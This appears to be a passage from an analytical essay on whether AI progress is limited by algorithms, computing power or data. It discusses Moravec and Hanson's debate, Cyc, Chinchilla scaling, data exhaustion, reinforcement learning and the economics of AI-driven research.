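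Mark Xu replied that each algorithm works well over a range of computing power. Within that range, a bigger computer gives better results, but beyond it the gains become small. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than the old one on a small computer. Its main advantage is that its results keep improving on computers too large for the old one to use well. Xu counted most of the resulting progress as hardware progress, because researchers had managed to find new algorithms as computers grew.

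Xu's description of the two kinds of program Kosoy compared seems right, but his way of assigning credit depends on researchers always finding the next algorithm in time. If they stop finding new ones, larger computers will bring less and less improvement, and the missing algorithm will be the bottleneck.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks AI is approaching that situation. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the second period, companies used pre-training, in which a large network learns from an enormous collection of text. More text, a larger network and more computing power reliably gave better results, so investing in them was much less risky than paying researchers to look for something new.

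But the supply of text is limited. Sutskever also doubted that making everything another hundred times larger would transform what AI can do. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that AI models generalize much worse than people, who are better at applying what they have learned to something different. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He also described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings the first one back when asked to fix the second.

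Sutskever soon clarified his position, writing on 28 November that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

He declined to describe his ideas, so it is hard to judge what that something is. He also has a commercial interest in the answer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but has less computing power than the largest AI companies, so it needs ideas to matter more than computing power.

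One technique he did discuss is the value function, a program's running estimate of how well a task is going. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before its final answer is scored. With a value function, it could detect much earlier that its approach was failing. Sutskever expects this to help, but he told Patel that models could do all the same things without a value function, only more slowly. A value function would therefore save computing power, and a company could use a larger computer instead. His claim about generalization is stronger, because he doubts that a larger computer will solve that problem.

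He takes people as proof that better generalization is possible, but he also allows that neurons may do more computing than we think. If so, better hardware might explain why people learn so efficiently, and estimates of the brain's computing power would be too low.

### LeCun and Byrnes on language models

The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun rejects language models more firmly. According to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), from the French magazine Alliancy, he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Part of his argument is that a small child learns from a large amount of sight and sound that a model trained on text never receives.

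The researcher Steven Byrnes also expects human-level AI to need a different kind of algorithm, one that shares the main ingredients of human intelligence. He thinks nobody has invented it yet, and that people could find it either by studying the brain or by discovering the same tricks independently. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revisits a scenario that was common in discussions of AI a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months.

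This could happen only if the world already had far more computing power than the right algorithm needed, a situation known as a hardware overhang. The discovery would then have large effects immediately, because nobody would have to wait for better computers.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm. Byrnes concedes that when a technology could make a lot of money, people rarely miss a huge breakthrough for years and then suddenly make it. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples don't help him much, because few people were spending their careers trying to improve suitcases, while AI companies spend billions looking for better methods. The human brain is better evidence because it generalizes well. But that doesn't prove that its methods would run on a cheap computer,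 especially if Sutskever's worry about neurons is correct.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

If today's models can't cope with unfamiliar problems, they should do badly on tests that nobody can prepare for by memorizing answers. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 as such a test, using interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about half a percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

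That gap did not last. The foundation reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). These results weaken the case that the March result showed current methods had reached their limit. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models improved because of more computing power, better algorithms or training on similar puzzles.

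Astra's result also depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available as it works. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness and doesn't show progress over time. The better harness is an improvement in algorithms, but the idea behind it is much smaller than the ones Sutskever and Byrnes are looking for.

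Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are harder to classify. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and the training process uses the grade for its answer to adjust the steps that led to it. These long attempts use a great deal of computing power. Sutskever first described the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning as a change from one type of scaling to another. He then told Patel that he wouldn't call it scaling, because the question was whether companies could find a more productive way to use their computers.

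Reasoning training is an algorithm, since it changes how a model learns. It also lets companies make good use of more computing power after pre-training runs short of text, which is the kind of advantage Xu described. This supports the view that making use of larger computers requires new ideas, but it gives less support to the picture of a small team working in a basement, because the method uses so much computing power.

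## The view that knowledge, data and experience are the constraint

A fast computer with a good method of learning still starts with no knowledge. When Turing proposed educating a program like a child, he compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism would be easy to program, but assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

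Some researchers think that the slow part of reaching human-level AI is giving programs enough knowledge, data and experience. If so, faster chips and better algorithms won't bring it much closer unless programs also have more to learn from.

### A million statements by hand

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the largest attempt to write the knowledge down. His earlier programs had made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but they stopped producing interesting results once they had exhausted the rules. He concluded that a program needs a broad base of common sense before it can learn much by itself.

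Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a program can't read without knowing facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, so a program would need common sense before it could learn from text. His solution was to enter a million statements by hand, after which he expected Cyc to begin learning by reading in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he started out knowing he had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

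In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how the staff did this. The staff might take a sentence about a horse going into a barn "while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then generalize this to "animals have heads", add that two animals don't share a head, and write both statements in formal logic. Software warned them when a new statement seemed to contradict an old one.

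By 1995 Cyc had its million statements, after about 100 person-years of work. But in an interview, WIRED's *CYC-O*, Lenat said his estimate of how many it needed had risen from one million rules to two million and then four million, because he had underestimated how ambiguous people are. He also wanted to add 20 to 40 million items of general knowledge over the following decade. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years.

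By 2023 the Cyc project had taken about 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of the effort Turing had calculated, which was sixty programmers working for fifty years. In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project produced 30 million rules and cost $200 million, and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

If Cyc had started to learn by itself, each new statement should have taken people much less time to add. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first million statements took about 12 minutes each, and the whole collection of 30 million averaged about 8 minutes each. These averages are rough because they include time spent on software, but the drop looks like an ordinary improvement in productivity. Lenat and Marcus also report that larger teams generally got less done in total.

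Cyc also had trouble using its stored knowledge. A single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of conclusions, almost all irrelevant to any particular question. Its general-purpose reasoning program was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the staff eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialized programs, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc's failure can't show that 30 million statements were too few, because a better algorithm might have done more with them.

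Lenat was right that a program needs common sense to understand ordinary sentences, but wrong to think that statistics couldn't supply it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, describes how language models exceeded 90% accuracy on a collection of similar pronoun puzzles. Nobody had to give the models facts such as "barns don't have heads"; they learned from large amounts of text, with some further training on puzzles of this kind.

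### Moravec's terabytes

Cyc's method could capture only knowledge that people can put into words. Moravec complained in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* that Cyc would have broad verbal knowledge but no visual, auditory, tactile or abstract understanding.

In a 1998 exchange, Hanson pointed out that AI researchers who thought their programs lacked knowledge blamed slow progress on the huge amount of it that somebody had to encode. He argued that if they were right, there was no particular reason to expect AI in those fields to improve at the same rate as computers.

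Moravec replied that unconscious thought needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. Hanson then asked whether he would admit that faster hardware might not speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec still thought computer power set the pace, but he accepted that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work.

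Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Turing's sixty programmers would need roughly 36 million years to write that much.

The human genome is too small to specify most of the brain's connections. By Moravec's figures, an insect has about 100,000 neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, which is enough to specify how they connect. A person has a million times as many neurons, but a genome of only a few billion bits. Moravec concluded that much of the human brain consists of regular structures that learning then shapes. The genome could still contain a very good learning method, so we can't infer from its size how much experience a machine would need.

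### Why a bigger model needs more data

Modern language models get their knowledge from text, and researchers have measured how much the amount of text matters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarized the results in a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built using it:

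L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text.

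The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original constants didn't match the data, partly because Hoffmann's software had stopped searching for the best fit too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

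Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table below compares the corrected formula's prediction for Chinchilla with its predictions for larger models and more text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
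| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.8924 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Even a model with unlimited parameters, trained on the same text as Chinchilla, would remove only about half of the loss that Chinchilla could in principle avoid. Reducing the other half, 0.0752, would require more text. A model ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times as much text, would do slightly better than the unlimited model. Training it would take a finite amount of computation, about 100 times Chinchilla's, because training compute grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

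With the original constants, an unlimited model would have had 0.142 of avoidable loss left, almost twice the corrected figure, and data would have looked like a much tighter constraint.

Hoffmann's paper was ambiguous about how many parameters some of its models had, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its main results, including the best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, hold under three different interpretations. The formula's predictions are less reliable far outside the original data. On one set of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times those of a rival formula when predicting the loss of larger models, and about twice as large when predicting the effect of more data. An unlimited model is as far outside the data as possible, so the 0.0752 figure is only an illustration.

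A small reduction in loss can also matter more than it appears to, because the formula measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't directly measure whether it can repair a program or plan an experiment.

### How much text is left?

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or somewhat earlier if companies train their models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Companies often do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

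These dates depend mainly on how quickly training sets grow. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest training sets grew two and a half times a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years. A stock of 1,000 trillion would delay the date by only about 16 months.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model can go through the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from new text. After that, repetition helps less and less. Companies can also use private documents and video, although these raise problems of permission and cost.

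According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data would add only about 0.011 to the loss of a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens. That dataset would be 600 times the size of the largest ones used to fit the formula, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it suggests that more text of the same kind wouldn't help much once a model has learned from most of the public web. If that model still fell short of human ability, it would need a different kind of data or a better way of learning.

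### What a child sees

LeCun thinks it would need a different kind of data. He compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In the version he has used in recent talks, two million fibres carry signals from the eyes to the brain, at about one byte per second each. The child has therefore received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

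A language model's training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, contains about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much, but a small child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone.

The comparison depends heavily on how much data each nerve fibre is assumed to carry. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun assumed 20 million bytes per second instead of two million. With the smaller training sets of the time, the higher rate gave the child about fifty times as much data as the model.

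The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives many bytes and learns very little. LeCun replies that a program needs repetitive data to discover regularities, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. But blind children learn to speak and reason without visual data, which is difficult to explain if visual data is what language models are missing, though touch and hearing might make up for some of it.

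If we count only words, though, a thirteen-year-old has probably heard and read about 100 million, while a large language model learns from at least 100,000 times as many. Either the child's other experience makes language much easier to learn, or the brain has a better learning method, as Sutskever suspects. If he is right, data is a constraint only because current algorithms need so much of it.

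### Learning by doing

David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton also think human data is running out, but they propose a different remedy. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a program can't go far beyond human knowledge by imitating people, so it should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over months or years rather than within single conversations.

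Silver and Sutton think the grades should also come from the world, not only from a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through practice. AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

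Mathematics and board games are the easiest cases for this argument, because a computer can immediately check whether a proof is valid or who has won. The results of the health assistant's advice might take months to appear, and they wouldn't show what different advice would have done. With a million users, the assistant could gather a million years of experience in one year, but it would still have to wait a year to learn about anything that takes a year to happen.

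### Making new data

Companies can use models to write more training material, known as synthetic data. The simplest method is to rewrite existing text. While developing its model Kimi K2 in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training ten times on the same text with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was about 24% with the first method and 29% with the second. The rewritten text contained no new facts, so the model must have learned more from the same facts.

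Repeating this process carelessly can make models worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. The output lost unusual material first and eventually became nonsense. In later experiments, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this by adding the synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it.

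A stronger method, which companies use to train reasoning models, is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this without showing the model any worked human solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The same method works for programming, because a computer can run the code and test whether it works. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

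A computer can score the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles automatically too, so practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the rapid rise in scores during 2026.

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would take about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models, and that robots have nothing close to this much experience. Simulated practice works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because small errors in simulating friction or soft materials can make a grip that worked in simulation fail in reality.

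Data from other sources can reduce the shortage. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot called π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its training included only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household jobs. Most of the rest came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and material from the web. The robot still made mistakes that a person wouldn't, but it needed far less experience of real homes than one might expect from Goldberg's comparison.

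### Can computation buy data?

AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model both used computing power to generate training data. If that worked for every task, a company that ran out of text could make up for it by buying more chips. The shortage of data would then be a shortage of hardware, and Hanson's objection would not refute Moravec's view.

Using computation in place of data works best when people already know the rules. The rules of Go determine who has won, and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, so a computer can work out the consequences without observing the world. But if nobody knows enough biology to simulate how a new drug affects the liver, computation can't show whether it causes damage, and somebody has to run a trial.

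Even in mathematics, practice may add less than it appears to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. In these experiments, training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally, an ability that came from text people had written.

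That result may not hold for longer training. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games and learned to play far better than any person, so practice can produce new abilities. Language models have a harder task, because they have to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. More computing power allows more attempts, but if the chance of success is one in a trillion, even a very large company will run out of money before it finds one. It would do better to look for easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or for a better learning method.

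Computing power can also make real experience more useful. A robotics company that has filmed a thousand hours of people folding laundry can train a larger model on the film, or use it to improve a simulation in which its robots practise. It then needs less film to reach the same standard. Experiments would have to establish how much computing power reduces the data needed, and the reduction will probably be different for laundry and for drug trials.

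## The view that more computing power brings the algorithms with it

Researchers discover most new AI algorithms by running experiments on computers. Faster computers let them test more ideas, including some that would have taken too long to run before. A shortage of computing power would then also cause a shortage of algorithms, so it would make little sense to ask which is the bottleneck.

If this is right, forecasters who extrapolate hardware trends don't need a separate forecast for algorithms. But researchers still have to think of the experiments, so the argument depends on how many of them it takes to make good use of a given amount of computing power. Hanson pressed Moravec on this in March 1998.

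### Why not dismiss most of the researchers?

Moravec had claimed that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' computers. Hanson asked which researchers' computers he meant. If he meant the typical researcher's, a funding agency could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

Moravec replied that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1% would have made each remaining researcher's computer 100 times as powerful, a gain of about seven years, but he expected the political backlash to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by Moravec's own logic the plan would still be worth it, because the remaining laboratories would have ten times as much computing power as before, a gain of more than three years if computers double in power annually.

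A few days later, Moravec offered a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and a workstation with support costs the same, so 1,000 researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year. The workstations start at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much. The cost of computing halves every year, and a million is about twenty doublings, so every researcher has a powerful enough machine in about year 20. If the agency dismisses some researchers and divides their computer budget among the rest, those who remain get one sooner.

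| Researchers | Computing power each, compared with the baseline | Year when the machines are powerful enough | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

The last column follows from the others and shows why Moravec doubted the last row. Ten people would have to make in 14 years all the discoveries that 1,000 people would have made in 20. He didn't think they could do enough trial and error, because many advances were lucky and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He attributed the rapid progress of information technology to hundreds of thousands of workers who made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones.

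That is a large concession, because the table gives only the years when the hardware is ready. Human-level AI arrives in those years only if the researchers have finished their part, so computing power sets the date only while there are enough researchers to keep up with it. Moravec may well have been right that computers were the scarcer input in 1998, but he didn't say how many lottery tickets the job needed, so we can't tell from his model whether 125 researchers would have been enough.

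Hanson asked Moravec for a production function, a formula linking research success to machines and staff, because he wanted to know how many trials were needed, what each one cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He added that if extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

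In practice, people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Suppose that quadrupling the staff only doubles the rate of progress. The agency would then need 400,000 people instead of 20,000 to do in one year what 1,000 researchers do in twenty, and it would pay twenty times as much in salaries.

### Looking only for what the machine can run

In his comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman wrote that more computing power improves programs directly. He added that it lets researchers run more experiments, train neural networks and refine how a chess program scores positions, and that it makes algorithms that need a large computer more attractive to work on. Because computing power had grown far more than the number of researchers, he thought it accounted for more of the progress.

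Suppose, for example, that computing power grew a millionfold while the number of researchers grew a hundredfold, and that research output is the square root of their product. The extra computing power then multiplies output by 1,000, and the extra researchers multiply it by ten. For the two contributions to be equal, the exponent on researchers would have to be three times the exponent on computing power.

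Xu's idea that each algorithm works well over a limited range of computing power explains why it is hard to divide credit between algorithms and computing power. An old algorithm might stop improving at 1,000 units of computing power, while a new one keeps improving up to a million. On a 1,000-unit computer, the new one does the same job with half the computation. Xu would credit the algorithm with that factor of two and attribute most of the later improvement to the thousandfold growth in computing power. But the old algorithm would have gained almost nothing from the larger computer, and few people would have bothered with the new algorithm if they had only the smaller one.

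Kosoy pointed out that, on Xu's account, algorithms are hardly a bottleneck. She found it suspicious that performance should keep rising smoothly with computing power while researchers switched between very different algorithms.

One explanation is that researchers choose which algorithms to look for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask why nobody has a design for superhuman AI that lacks only a large enough computer. They suggest that nobody has an incentive to look for one, and that nobody could check whether it worked. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might instead look for algorithms that get more out of small computers, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Computing power would then determine what kind of algorithm researchers find, which is a weaker claim than that it determines whether they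 find one.

The difference matters if the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In the first, an AI system's capability is the quality of its algorithms, A, multiplied by its training compute, T. In the second, better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them, so capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability from 100 to 10,000 in the first case, but leaves it at 100 in the second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, history has been closer to the second case.

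### Ten times as many researchers

The formula that Whitfill and Wu use to combine computing power, K, and researchers, L, into research effort, F, is the first part of a production function of the kind Hanson asked for. The second part converts research effort into better algorithms:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement in the algorithms is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

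Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a company starts with K, L and F all equal to 1. It then hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, so that computing power and researchers are poor substitutes,

F = 1 / (½ × 1/K + ½ × 1/L) = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.82.

If σ is 2, so that they are good substitutes,

F = (½√K + ½√L)² = (½ + ½ × √10)² = 4.33.

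| Researchers | Computing power | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | unchanged | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | unchanged | 2.0 | 30 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 | 10 |

If labor is a poor substitute for computing power, the new researchers spend most of their time waiting for a computer. Hiring 100 times as many people then achieves barely more than hiring ten times as many, but having ten times as many people and ten times as many chips raises research effort tenfold. If labor is a good substitute, researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

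The example shows a weakness in Shulman's argument. If computing power and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, and computing power has grown a millionfold while the number of researchers has grown a hundredfold, then computing power is now plentiful and the number of researchers limits progress. His conclusion would still hold if the two were good substitutes, or if experiments needed more and more computing power as AI models got larger.

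### What companies spend on experiments

The size of experiments also explains why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, are so different. Over the years they studied, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. The two versions of their model imply opposite interpretations of this change.

Suppose, for illustration, that computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs a hundred times as much as before. If research depends on the amount of computing power, companies bought more of it because it was cheap, so it must be a good substitute for staff. If research depends instead on full-scale experiments, companies spent a larger share of their money on them even though they had become much more expensive, which suggests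 that extra staff couldn't replace them.

The results were similar when Whitfill and Wu looked only at DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. At 0.89, with equal weights, a fixed supply of chips would limit research effort to roughly 300 times its starting level, which is so high that the limit would hardly matter in practice.

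Companies pay for a lot of experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. It then estimated what OpenAI paid to train the released or announced versions of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable number of chips by the length of the training run and the price of renting a chip.

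These final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development computing in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. Final training runs accounted for about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

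Spending on experiments overstates how much computation they use, because chips sit idle while researchers fix mistakes or wait for the next run. Even so, companies wouldn't spend several times as much on preparation as on the final product if their researchers could work out the best algorithm on paper. The spending is good evidence that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show how many of them a larger staff could have avoided.

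Epoch's figures also raise doubts about the estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, but the figures suggest that much of what OpenAI called training was experiments. The error does not matter if the true ratio stayed the same every year. If the ratio changed, the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because that version of the model in effect assumes that every company could always run the same number of full-scale experiments.

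### The cost of past discoveries

Another approach is to add up the computation behind particular discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He wanted to know whether governments could slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting access to computers. For each improvement, he totalled the operations used to train all the models in the original publication.

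Many of the discoveries took little computation. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Barnett found that researchers could still have made half of the discoveries if they had never used more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or if they had owned only eight H100s, the chips leading companies were using in 2024.

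This is the best evidence against the idea that discoveries need huge computers. However, Barnett could count only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work that each discovery built on, and most of the later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. The computation in the published experiments also grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than computing got cheaper. That could mean the easy discoveries are running out, or that researchers use whatever machines they have.

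If we treat an instruction as equivalent to a FLOP, the 2017 transformer experiments would have taken about 2,500 years on the 500-MIPS computers that AI researchers had in 1998. A researcher who had thought of the transformer then could have run a much smaller test, but the result would probably have been discouraging enough to justify giving up on the idea. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that an older design works better than the transformer in small models. They also trained small language models themselves and found that methods designed for large scale made the smallest ones worse.

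So discovering an algorithm may not require the most powerful computer of its day, but it does require one powerful enough to show that the algorithm works. Computers in the 1990s probably weren't powerful enough to show that the transformer works.

### AI systems that do AI research

Moravec and Hanson assumed that researchers were people. If AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by using more computing power to run more copies of them. Whitfill and Wu add this to their model by letting L include the AI researchers that a company's chips can run. Suppose the chips can run 1,000 of them. If those researchers find an algorithm that halves the computation each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000, which may find the next improvement sooner.

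But these researchers also need computers for their experiments. If σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many copies the company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning discoveries get easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced runaway progress.

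Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each additional point on the index has come with about 15% more training compute, and they assume that making algorithms 15% more efficient would also add a point. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so research effort has had to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if each additional point of AI capability raised research effort by more than 15%.

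The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point.

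I wouldn't rely much on the gap between 9% and 15%. The threshold is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI companies would already have passed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI models for its own programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

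The research organisation METR has also produced some direct evidence on what happens when a company spends more on AI researchers. It set AI agents to work on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. In this test, more computing power brought better algorithms, but only the ones that were easiest to find. The agents' results came from a single run, and later models may do better.

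Newer work hasn't settled how much the need for experiments limits AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves the shortage of computing power for experiments to future work.

### What would show the view wrong?

This view is easy to defend even if it is wrong, because computers have been getting faster for as long as AI research has existed. Every new algorithm arrived after some improvement in hardware, so somebody can always credit the hardware. Shulman accepted that if computing power and research labour had grown in perfect step, nobody could tell from history which of them had contributed more at the margin. He suggested looking at sudden changes, such as when researchers began using graphics chips for general computation.

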